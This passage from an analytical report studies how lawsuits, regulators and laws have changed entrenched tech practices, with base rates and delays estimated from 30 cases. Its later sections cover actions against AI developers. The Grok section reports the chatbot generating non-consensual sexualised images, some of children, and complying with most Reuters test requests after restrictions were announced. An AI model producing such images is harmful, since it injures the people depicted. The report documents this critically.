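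More than doubling was a modest gain in absolute numbers, because Firefox averaged only about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices in the EU over the whole period. The researchers had no data on other browsers, so they can't tell how much Safari lost or whether some new users came from other small browsers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven authors, yet its *Six Million Selections Later* calls the researchers independent. It also reports that people have chosen Firefox on these screens more than six million times, but some of them may already have been using Firefox.

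Even so, the comparison with 43 other countries makes this much better evidence than exists for Microsoft's browser screen of 2010.

### Paying people to switch search engine

It is hard to tell from market data whether people stay with Google because they prefer it, find switching a nuisance, or have never tried anything else. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment to separate these explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users through a survey website, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so differences between the groups should reflect the treatments and chance.

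One group of about 150 Google users had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% of them, roughly two people, chose Microsoft's Bing. The sample is small, but the result fits the small effect of the European choice screen.

The researchers offered a second group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Everyone in the group then had to actively choose a search engine. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched kept Bing when the payments ended. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

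A third group was offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back. Four in five accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later. Asked why, 38% said they preferred it and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. A default therefore works partly through inattention and partly by determining which product people get to know.

The researchers used these responses to model the desktop market and simulate several policies. The last column shows the estimated gain or loss to users in dollars, based on how strongly they prefer each search engine.

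| Simulated policy | Change in market share | Value to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default on every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default, then a choice screen later | Google loses 15 points | About zero |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | Bing gains 13 points | Gain of $6 |

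Giving Bing Google's data on searches and clicks had almost no effect in the simulation. The data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click only from 23.5% to 24.8%, and users in the experiment did not respond much to better results. This is a discouraging sign for the remedy in the US case against Google Search, which requires data sharing but lets Google keep paying for defaults. But the researchers call this part of their work speculative. They also found that extra data helps less as a search engine grows, so a competitor much smaller than Bing might benefit more.

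The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may respond unusually strongly to $10. The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe a similar experiment that includes iPhones, but they have not yet reported results. Allcott and two co-authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and a third co-author has consulted for Google.

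### Whether lower app commissions reach buyers

Developers have long argued that Apple's commission makes apps more expensive. The best available test began in March 2024, when Apple offered developers in the EU new terms in response to the DMA. Developers who accepted them usually paid a 20% commission on App Store sales instead of 30%. *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025) compared their prices in the three months before and after they switched. Apple supported the study, which covers about 21,000 products and 41 million transactions.

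A developer who earned €7 from a €10 product under the old commission could have cut the price to €8.75 and still earned €7. But developers left 86% of prices unchanged, raised 5% and lowered 9%, and the median cut was only 2.5%. Some prices would have fallen anyway. Among the developers who switched in September 2024, 7% of prices fell afterwards, compared with 4% around the same month a year earlier, when their commission had not changed.

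Choi also describes an American example, in which fewer than 5% of small developers' apps had any price cut after Apple halved their commission in 2021.

Basic economics can explain why developers might not lower prices after a commission cut, without assuming that they are unusually greedy. Suppose a developer charges a price *p*, pays a commission rate *t* and spends *c* to serve each extra buyer. It earns (1 − *t*)*p* − *c* on each sale, so it will choose the same price as a developer who pays no commission but has costs of *c*/(1 − *t*) per sale. For virtual coins in a game, *c* is almost zero, so the commission has almost no effect on the best price. If each sale costs the developer €4, cutting the commission from 30% to 20% lowers the effective cost from €5.71 to €5.00, and some of that saving should reach buyers.

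Llanes and Madio (2025), in *App Store Competition*, model developers who also earn money from their users through ads or data, and find that a lower commission can even lead to higher prices. A high commission makes each sale less valuable relative to the ad revenue from a new user, so developers charge less to attract users. When the commission falls, they have less reason to keep prices low.

Choi's study has important limits. The developers chose to adopt the new terms. Most of the analysis covers only three months, although the result was similar over eight months for the earliest adopters. The study also covers only App Store prices. A developer trying to draw customers to its own website would keep its App Store price high and offer the discount on the website, which the study would not capture.

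In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, ruling on a class action against Apple, reached a much higher figure, finding that developers had passed 50% of Apple's overcharge on to users. The tribunal was assessing past overcharges to award damages. Nobody had observed prices after a fee cut, and prices that rose to cover a fee may not fall when the fee does.

*US Consumer Benefits of Unlocking Competition in App Distribution on Smartphones* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that Americans could save $8.9 billion a year if competition reduced the average commission from about 26% to 3%. The report was prepared for the Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns against app store rules, and it assumes that developers would pass on 71% of their savings. The 71% is the average of the tribunal's 50% and a rate of more than 90% for apps that are expensive to run. If developers passed on 50%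 for all apps, the saving would be about $6.3 billion.

Only Choi's study is based on what developers did after a commission fell, so it deserves more weight than the other two figures, even though Apple paid for it. The lower commission still benefited developers, who kept about €20 million in three months, and the DMA is also meant to make markets fairer for businesses that depend on gatekeepers.

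### When the practice changed but the market did not

Google's change to how its search results link to Google Maps is the clearest example of a real change that hardly affected competition. In January 2024, to comply with the DMA, Google stopped linking the maps in its European desktop search results to Google Maps. Pape and Rossi (2026), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, compared 25 EU countries with countries outside the EU over the following year. Desktop visits to Google Maps did not change significantly. People searched for "maps" or "Google Maps" over 21% more often and reached the site that way instead, while Bing Maps gained no measurable traffic.

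Google had complied by removing its own link without adding links to competitors, so users saw nothing new to try. The search results also kept a "directions" button that led to Google's own navigation service. Displaying other maps might have had more effect by letting users try them. Allcott and colleagues similarly found that a period of using Bing had more effect than a choice screen.

The case histories show the same pattern. Few apps connected to WhatsApp, and hardly anyone bought Windows without its media player. When an order removes a restriction, most people won't switch unless they already know and like the alternative. The exceptions among these studies are Russia and Turkey, where users already had Yandex as an alternative.

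The studies differ from the case histories on which rules mattered. Apple's browser screen, which looked like a minor dispute, produced the largest relative gain for a competitor in any study of an actual rule. The long fight over app commissions involved far more money, but early evidence suggests buyers may receive little of it.

The privacy studies also show that some firms respond quickly. Thousands of ordinary websites dropped vendors within days of the GDPR taking effect, before anyone had been fined, while Meta kept personalising ads for years. The websites could remove a few vendors cheaply and add them back later, but Meta would have had to give up much of its European income. A rule's average effect across an industry is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the dominant firm will give up its main source of revenue.

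## Calculating the base rate and the typical delay

The case histories cover 30 official challenges to technology practices, of which 11 (37%) had led to real change by December 2026. That rate depends on how one codes borderline cases, how one treats unfinished ones, and how the cases were selected.

### Coding the cases

Each row in the table covers one practice in one jurisdiction. Where a single law covered two firms together, they share a row. The other rules are:

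- Repeated challenges to the same practice in the same place count once, starting with the earliest. Google's self-preferencing in Europe is therefore one case, although the European Commission pursued it under two sets of rules.
- If an investigation began before any complaint, lawsuit or bill, the clock starts with the investigation.
- A new law counts as the formal order from the day legislators adopted it, if it bans or requires the specific conduct. Orders under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) therefore date from September 2022, not from the Commission's later decisions.
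- Change is partial if the firm gave up a substantial part of the practice's value and also kept a substantial part.
- A plus sign marks a censored case, with time counted to 5 December 2026. "Never" means that the challenge ended without any.

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over much the same advertising conduct as in the American ad tech case. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem. The European remedy was still unsettled when the American judge refused to order a sale, so the European case counts as a formal order.

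Epic's case against Google gets two rows because it challenged both Google's treatment of rival app stores and its payment rules. Google said it would carry rival stores inside its own American store from 22 July 2026 (Siddiqui 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). Three weeks later the judge gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that made those stores hard to install (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). He also wants monthly compliance reports (Law360, *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*). It is too early to call this real change.

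For consistency, Epic's case against Apple also gets two rows. Leaving out the claims that Epic lost would flatter the record.

The first 11 rows are lawsuits, the next nine are cases that a regulator decided or settled, and the last ten are new laws. Figures in brackets are years since the challenge began.

| Practice and place | Challenge began | Formal order | Change | Furthest outcome | Status, December 2026 |
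|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, bundled pricing, US | Jan 1969 | None | Never | No order | Closed |
| AT&T, control of local lines, US | Nov 1974 | Aug 1982 (7.8) | Jan 1984 (9.1) | Real change | Closed |
| Microsoft, browser and contracts, US | May 1998 | Nov 2002 (4.5) | Nov 2002 (4.5) | Partial change | Closed |
| Facebook, photo tagging, US | Apr 2015 | Feb 2021 (5.9) | Nov 2021 (6.6) | Real change | Holding |
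| Apple, ban on payment links, US | Aug 2020 | Sep 2021 (1.1) | Apr 2025 (4.7) | Real change | Future fee undecided |
| Apple, ban on rival stores and payment systems, US | Aug 2020 | None | Never | No order | Closed |
| Google, app payment rules, US | Aug 2020 | Oct 2024 (4.2) | Oct 2025 (5.2) | Partial change | In force to Nov 2027 |
| Google, limits on rival app stores, US | Aug 2020 | Oct 2024 (4.2) | 6.3+ | Formal order | In force to Nov 2027 |
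| Google, search defaults, US | Oct 2020 | Dec 2025 (5.1) | 6.1+ | Formal order | Under appeal |
| Meta, purchase of rivals, US | Dec 2020 | None | 6.0+ | No order | Under appeal |
| Google, ad tech, US | Jan 2023 | Sep 2026 (3.6) | 3.9+ | Formal order | In litigation |
| Microsoft, server information, EU | Dec 1998 | Mar 2004 (5.3) | Oct 2007 (8.9) | Real change | Closed |
| Microsoft, media player, EU | Feb 2000 | Mar 2004 (4.1) | Never | Nominal compliance | Closed |
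| Microsoft, browser, EU | Dec 2007 | Dec 2009 (2.0) | Mar 2010 (2.2) | Real change | Lapsed in 2014 |
| Google, self-preferencing in search, EU | Nov 2009 | Jun 2017 (7.6) | Sep 2026 (16.8) | Partial change | Under review |
| YouTube, ads on children's videos, US | Apr 2018 | Sep 2019 (1.4) | Jan 2020 (1.7) | Real change | In force |
| Meta, personalised ads, EU | May 2018 | Jan 2023 (4.6) | Jan 2026 (7.6) | Partial change | Under review |
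| Apple, dating app payments, Netherlands | Apr 2019 | Aug 2021 (2.4) | Never | Nominal compliance | Closed |
| Google, ad tech, EU | Jun 2021 | Sep 2025 (4.2) | 5.5+ | Formal order | Remedy unsettled |
| Google, cookie banner, France | Jun 2021 | Jan 2022 (0.6) | Apr 2022 (0.9) | Real change | In force |
| Apple, app payment rules, Japan | Oct 2016 | Jun 2024 (7.7) | Dec 2025 (9.2) | Partial change | In force |
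| Apple, app payment links, EU | Mar 2019 | Sep 2022 (3.5) | Jun 2025 (6.3) | Partial change | Under appeal |
| Apple and Google, app payments, South Korea | Mid-2020 | Aug 2021 (1.1) | 6.4+ | Nominal compliance | Unresolved |
| Google, app payment links, EU | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 (1.8) | 6.0+ | Formal order | Under review |
| Apple, features closed to rival devices, EU | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 (1.8) | 6.0+ | Formal order | Phasing in |
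| Google, search data, EU | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 (1.8) | 6.0+ | Formal order | Sharing due Jan 2027 |
| WhatsApp, closed network, EU | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 (1.8) | Nov 2025 (4.9) | Real change | In force |
| Apple, default browser, EU | Dec 2020 | Sep 2022 (1.8) | Mar 2024 (3.2) | Real change | In force |
| TikTok, ads to teenagers, EU | Dec 2020 | Oct 2022 (1.8) | Jul 2023 (2.6) | Real change | In force |
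| Apple, own charging port, EU | Sep 2021 | Nov 2022 (1.2) | Sep 2023 (2.0) | Real change | In force |

Eleven challenges led to real change, six to partial change and three to only nominal compliance. Another seven have produced a formal order whose effect is not yet clear, and three have produced no order.

Some of these labels are debatable. Counting IBM's separate software pricing, Apple's halved link fee in Japan and Microsoft's American settlement as real change would raise the total to 14. A stricter coder might reduce it to eight by rejecting the Microsoft browser screen because it lapsed, Apple's zero fee because it could lapse, and WhatsApp because it has connected only two small apps.

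### From a count to a base rate

With so few cases, the observed rate could differ noticeably from the underlying one. The beta-binomial model gives a range for the underlying rate. It assumes that each challenge succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others, so the chance of seeing *s* successes in *n* cases is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). A uniform prior treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any cases are observed. Combining the two gives a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution for *p*, with a mean of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

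The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so three successes in three cases give a mean of 0.80 instead of 1.00. The imaginary cases affect the mean less as real cases accumulate.

In the Commission's study of its own remedies, which Arenas summarised, firms fully implemented nine of the 12 remedies that received a verdict. This gives Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 10/14, or 0.71, and a 95% probability that *p* lies between 0.46 and 0.91. Five of the 12 were fully effective, so the mean for effectiveness is 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.68.

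Only one of the five technology remedies was fully effective. The mean estimate of the success rate is 0.29, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the data can't show whether such remedies almost always fail or succeed more often than not.

The same method applied to the 30 challenges gives these estimates:

| Definition of success | Count | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal order, among all challenges | 27 of 30 | 0.88 | 0.74–0.96 |
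| Real change, among all challenges | 11 of 30 | 0.38 | 0.22–0.55 |
| Real change, among formal orders | 11 of 27 | 0.41 | 0.24–0.59 |
| Real change, leaving out the seven unclear orders | 11 of 23 | 0.48 | 0.29–0.67 |
| Real or partial change, among all challenges | 17 of 30 | 0.56 | 0.39–0.73 |
| Real or partial change, leaving out the seven unclear orders | 17 of 23 | 0.72 | 0.53–0.87 |

The choice of definition affects the estimate almost as much as the small sample does. Counting partial change as success and ignoring unfinished cases gives a success rate of about 70%, while counting only real change and treating every unfinished case as a failure gives a little under 40%. The lower figure is too low as a forecast, since some of the seven unfinished cases will probably succeed. It is still the better starting point, because a partial change, such as halving a commission, leaves the practice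 in place.

The alternative codings matter less. Eight successes would give a mean of 0.28 and 14 would give 0.47, both inside the interval for 11.

### Why finished cases understate the delay

The 11 challenges that reached real change took 4.3 years on average, with a median of 3.2. These figures underestimate the likely delay in a new case because they leave out censored cases, those that have not yet reached real change. For example, six of the DMA challenges started by December 2020. The two that count as real change took 3.2 and 4.9 years, and any of the others that succeed will have taken more than six years.

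The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, includes unfinished cases without requiring a guess about when they will end. Each case stays in the count for as long as it has been observed. Whenever one or more cases reach the outcome, the method multiplies the share still waiting by (1 − *d*/*r*), where *d* is the number of cases that did so at that moment and *r* is the number still in the count just before it.

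The ten rows for new laws are enough to work through by hand. Here the outcome is at least partial change:

| Years since start | Event | Cases in the count | Share still unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Apple's charging port changes | 10 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2.6 | TikTok stops personalising ads for teenagers | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 3.2 | Apple offers a choice of browser | 8 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
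| 4.9 | WhatsApp connects to other apps | 7 | 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.60 |
| 6.0 | Three unfinished DMA cases leave the count | 6 | 0.60 |
| 6.3 | Apple partly changes its EU link terms | 3 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |
| 6.4 | South Korea's unfinished case leaves the count | 2 | 0.40 |
| 9.2 | Apple partly changes its terms in Japan | 1 | 0.40 × 0/1 = 0 |

The median delay is 6.3 years, when the share first falls to half or less. The six finished cases alone average 4.7 years. The three DMA cases never change the share directly, but they drop out of the count at 6.0 years, so the next event reduces the share by more. The last line shows the method's weakness. When only one case remains, its outcome reduces the estimate to zero, which is not evidence that every such law works within ten years.

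Half of the 30 challenges had a formal order within 3.6 years. Real change takes much longer. An estimated 27% of challenges achieve it within five years and 48% within a little over nine, when the last of the 11 successes occurred. The median is therefore more than nine years, if half of such challenges ever succeed. Defeated cases stay in the total throughout because they can no longer succeed. If partial change counts as success, the median is 7.6 years, compared with 4.9 for the finished cases alone.

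The estimates beyond about seven years depend on a few old cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. The method also assumes that unfinished cases have the same prospects as finished ones did at the same age. That assumption may be optimistic if the easy cases finish first.

#### Moving the starting point

Japan is the clearest example of how much the measured delay depends on the start date. Its smartphone law passed less than two months after the bill was introduced, but 7.7 years after the regulator began its first investigation of Apple's rules. The shorter figure is useful for forecasting only when a bill already has the votes.

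The choice of order date matters less. If the DMA rows use the Commission's first decision as the order date, where there is one, the median delay to an order rises from 3.6 to 4.2 years. An estimated 23% of orders produce real change within a year of being issued, and 47% within four years. Many of the early successes were settlements or rules that set a firm date.

### Comparing routes, remedies and money at stake

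| Route | Real change | Mean and 95% interval | Median years to order | Median years to at least partial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 3 of 11 | 0.31 (0.10–0.57) | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Regulator's decision or settlement | 4 of 9 | 0.45 (0.19–0.74) | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| New law | 4 of 10 | 0.42 (0.17–0.69) | 1.8 | 6.3 |

The success rates are too uncertain to rank. New laws look faster partly because six of the ten entries for them in the table come from one law, the DMA, and the table has no bills that failed. Counting the 2021 US bills on app stores and self-preferencing, which expired when that Congress ended, would lower the success rate for legislation and lengthen its median delay.

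The effect of remedy type can't be tested properly, because AT&T's break-up is the only structural remedy among the 27 orders. It succeeded, but the government sought break-ups in five other American cases and didn't get a lasting one in any of them.

The size of the income at stake separates the practices that really changed from those that didn't better than anything else. Fourteen practices directly brought in app commissions or a large amount of advertising revenue: the nine app store cases, Google's search defaults, its self-preferencing, its ad tech business in two places, and Meta's personalised ads. Only one of these, Apple's American payment links, has reached real change, so the mean estimated rate is 0.13, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.32. Ten of the other 16 practices reached real change, for a mean of 0.61 (0.38 to 0.82).

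I would not normally trust a split that someone drew after seeing the results, and this one has that problem.

Nine of the 14 cases also concern the same two companies' app stores. AT&T's control of local lines arguably belongs in the group too, which would make the count two of 15. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a forecaster should ask how much the firm stands to lose before asking which kind of authority is involved.

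### Biases in the list of cases

The list contains only practices that somebody officially challenged, so the rate for all entrenched practices must be lower than 0.38. The 0.88 rate for formal orders is the least reliable estimate, because cases with an order leave more of a record and most complaints under European privacy law end without even a fine.

Famous cases are over-represented, which biases the results in both directions. Disputes become famous when a lot of money is involved and the firm fights for years, which makes regulation look slower and less successful than it is in ordinary cases. But the charger, the French cookie banner and TikTok's teenage ads are clear successes, and they are well known partly because regulation worked. Without those three, the count is eight of 27 and the mean falls to 0.31.

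Omissions have the opposite effect. The list leaves out IBM's 1984 settlement with the Commission and the rulings on Google's Android contracts in the EU, Russia and Turkey, because their dates or results are less clear. If three of those four were real changes, the count would be 14 of 34 and the mean 0.42. The list also leaves out the American cases against Amazon and Apple that have not yet reached trial, which makes orders look somewhat quicker and more certain than they are.

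Apple or Google is the target in 19 of the 30 cases, and both reuse terms that one country has accepted. The model assumes independent cases, so this repetition makes its interval too narrow, though it doesn't bias the estimate in a known direction. If the 30 cases are only as informative as 15 independent ones, the interval for real change widens from 0.22–0.55 to about 0.18–0.62.

Some practices would have ended without regulation. Apple was already moving its other devices to USB-C, and Facebook had its own reasons to drop photo tagging. Crediting regulation for such changes overstates its effect, but this matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a challenged practice will still exist in ten years.

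On balance, the selection probably overstates the success rate for a challenge picked at random and understates the delays. The size of the error is a matter of judgement, because nobody has a full list of challenges to compare with.

### Deterrence

A table of cases cannot include practices that firms never started because they feared the law. If Jonathan Baker is right that this deterrence is large, counting only the 11 reversals greatly understates the value of enforcement.

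The evidence is mixed. Europe's privacy law led many websites to cut trackers before the first fines, but the ruling against Microsoft's exclusive contracts did not stop Google from paying for exclusivity.

Deterrence is mostly a reason to value enforcement more, not to raise the base rate. A practice that a firm abandons at the planning stage never becomes entrenched, so it is weak evidence of the odds of removing one that has. Deterrence may even lower the base rate, because firms give up their least defensible practices early and leave regulators to challenge the ones that firms think are worth defending.

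### What forecasters expected

Prediction markets and forecasting sites hosted questions on several of these cases before they were decided, mostly about break-ups. When the Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell Chrome in November 2024, traders on Polymarket raised the odds of a sale from just under 15% to as high as 40%, before the odds settled at about 30%, according to Android Authority's *What are the odds Google will end up having to actually sell* (2024). The rise looks like an overreaction, because the government had asked for a structural remedy in every earlier case of this kind, so the request was weak evidence that a judge would grant it.

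But if that Polymarket result comes from the market whose terms Struct reproduces, it isn't a fair test of the traders, because the market closed on 31 May 2025, three months before the judge ruled.

Good Judgment Open's *In US v. Google, will the US trial court order a structural reorganization* (2025) is a better test, because it stayed open until the ruling. The crowd's final forecast was 37% for a structural remedy, and the judge ordered none. On Good Judgment Open's *In FTC v. Meta Platforms (Facebook), will the trial court rule* (2025), the crowd gave the government a 14% chance of beating Meta, and the government lost. A third question, Good Judgment Open's *In US v. Google LLC, will the US trial court order* (2025), asked about a forced sale in the ad tech case by 30 May 2026. At one point the forecast was 35%, down 13 points in a month. The court had not ruled by that date, and its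 ruling in September ordered no sale.

The crowds correctly leaned towards "no" in all three cases, but that doesn't show that they were well calibrated or that they overestimated the government's chances. If their probabilities were exactly right and the cases were independent, all three would have ended in "no" about 35% of the time (0.63 × 0.86 × 0.65). The crowds were also small, with 32 forecasters on the search question and 26 on Meta.

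A 37% forecast was defensible before the ruling. The question counted a trial court's order even if a higher court later reversed it, and the judge in the Microsoft case had ordered a break-up in 2000. A forecaster who looked only at that precedent would have gone well above 37%, while one who started from Crandall's count of three comparable break-ups in 336 civil cases would have gone below 1%. Metaculus' *Will the US break up Google before 1 January 2026?* (2024) shows a community forecast of 5%, closer to the lower figure, though its question may have required more than a trial court's order.

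Each of these questions was about what a court would decide. But whether the practice changes depends on whether Apple keeps Google as its default, and a forecaster who correctly expected no break-up of Google would still not know what Apple will do.

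## Laws, orders and lawsuits aimed at AI developers so far

Officials have made AI developers change their products, sometimes within weeks. Most of these changes undid a new feature or a rule that was only months old. By early December 2026, no law, order or lawsuit had clearly made a leading AI developer give up an established source of income.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In March 2023 a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. One of its reasons was a lack of information for users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

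OpenAI's management met the authority on 5 April. Over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked for the order to be lifted, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The authority then set conditions, most of them due by 30 April. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask users' ages, and let people correct or delete false statements about themselves. People who had never used ChatGPT also gained a right to object to the use of their data for training.

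Under another condition, OpenAI could no longer justify training on users' data by claiming that it needed the data to perform a contract, the argument that European regulators had rejected for Meta's ads a few months earlier. It had to rely on consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis instead.

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, when OpenAI said it had met the Garante's conditions. That was 29 days after the order and 17 days after the Garante set the conditions.

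OpenAI lost about four weeks of business in Italy, but it kept training models on personal data. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that it was still unclear whether the company had a valid legal basis for the data it had already used. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court. The new notices and rights were real changes, but OpenAI's compliance on training looks more nominal.

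### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta offers its AI assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp, and used to let other companies offer theirs there. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that would exclude rival general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, starting 15 January 2026.

The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp (*A576*, 2025) when it added the new WhatsApp business solution terms to the case on 25 November. On 22 December, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*). Meta exempted Italian phone numbers before the ban began, according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

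From 16 February, 56 days after the order, Meta charged providers of rival assistants in Italy €0.0572 per reply for the access it had to allow. A spokesperson quoted by Neowin said Meta was introducing the charge where the law required it to admit these assistants.

The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and told Meta two months later that it planned to impose interim measures, as Kirkwood reported in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (2026). In March Meta readmitted rival AI chatbots elsewhere in Europe, also for a fee. Fees ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*.

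At those prices, an assistant that sent one user ten replies a day would owe Meta about €17 a month in Italy and up to €40 in the most expensive country. Many chatbot users pay nothing. Meta now sells businesses its own AI agent for about 4 to 5 US cents a message, which covers both AI processing and delivery (Meta, 2026). It had charged rivals in Italy almost 7 cents for delivery alone. The products differ, but the comparison makes it hard to explain the fee as the cost of delivering a message.

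The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and said in April that it intended to order free access. On 12 May WhatsApp suspended the fee for a month to allow negotiations, Crofts reported in *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee* (2026). The two sides did not reach a deal, and on 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This was its second interim order since 2004, after the one against Broadcom.

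Apple's 27% charge on outside purchases lasted 15 months, while Meta suspended its similar European fee after ten weeks. The Commission was better placed than the judge in Apple's case because it could still write its order to cover the fee and could point to an earlier period when Meta had charged nothing.

The order also required little of Meta. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the competition commissioner stressed that Meta needed no new engineering and only had to return to what it had done until January. The order will last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

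*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". That argument was weak in June, because Meta had not charged any ordinary business for replies to customers since November 2024. It became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging all businesses for those replies, because free access would now give a rival chatbot better terms than a shop or an airline. Meta's notice of the new charges does not mention the EU order, so it leaves unclear whether rival assistants in Europe are exempt.

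Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Meta could bring back the fee if it wins or if the Commission eventually closes the case.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children.

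On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public posts. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. That day, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including subscribers. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after 22, once the company had promised further safeguards.

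It is hard to say which authority prompted the restrictions, because the first came before any block and the second followed several official actions within five days. The restrictions worked poorly at first. In mid-January, Reuters reporters tested Grok by asking it to alter photos of colleagues, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In a second round at the end of the month, it complied with 29 of 43.

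In March a court in Amsterdam ordered Grok's developer, xAI, to stop the chatbot from making such images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. xAI had already publicly accepted that Grok should not make them, so the judge was mostly enforcing an existing promise.

| Case | First order or block | When the firm changed course | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023 | Met the conditions after 29 days | About four weeks of Italian use | Training on personal data |
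| WhatsApp, Italy | 22 December 2025 | Within 24 days, before its ban took effect | Its ban on rivals | A fee for each reply, from day 56 |
| WhatsApp, EU | 9 June 2026 | Suspended the fee 28 days before the order | Its ban and the fee, for now | The chance to restore them on appeal |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Announced wider limits after 4 days | A recent use of its image editor | Image generation in general |

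None of the four cases reversed an entrenched practice. Meta's ban was two months old when Italy acted, and using Grok to undress people in photographs had been common for only a few weeks. ChatGPT itself was four months old. These cases are good evidence that an authority can act within days when it can cut off access to a market, or when a firm only has to go back to what it did before.

### Statutes

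#### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU adopted it 3.1 years later. Its requirements take effect in stages. Its bans on a short list of practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had to document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

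The most demanding rules cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. They were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, with the technical standards unfinished and companies asking for more time, the Commission proposed postponing them. Most of the rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. No firm had to defy the law or win in court to get the postponement, which lengthened the time from bill to compliance for most high-risk uses from 5.3 to 6.6 years.

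In response to the outcry over Grok, the same package adds a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

#### American state laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would also have required developers to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

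A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law lets each developer decide what risk is acceptable and change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

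New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision in a similar way. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's. The signed law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

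| Law | What it requires of developers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Avoid specified uses | Binding since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most powerful, risk reduction | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
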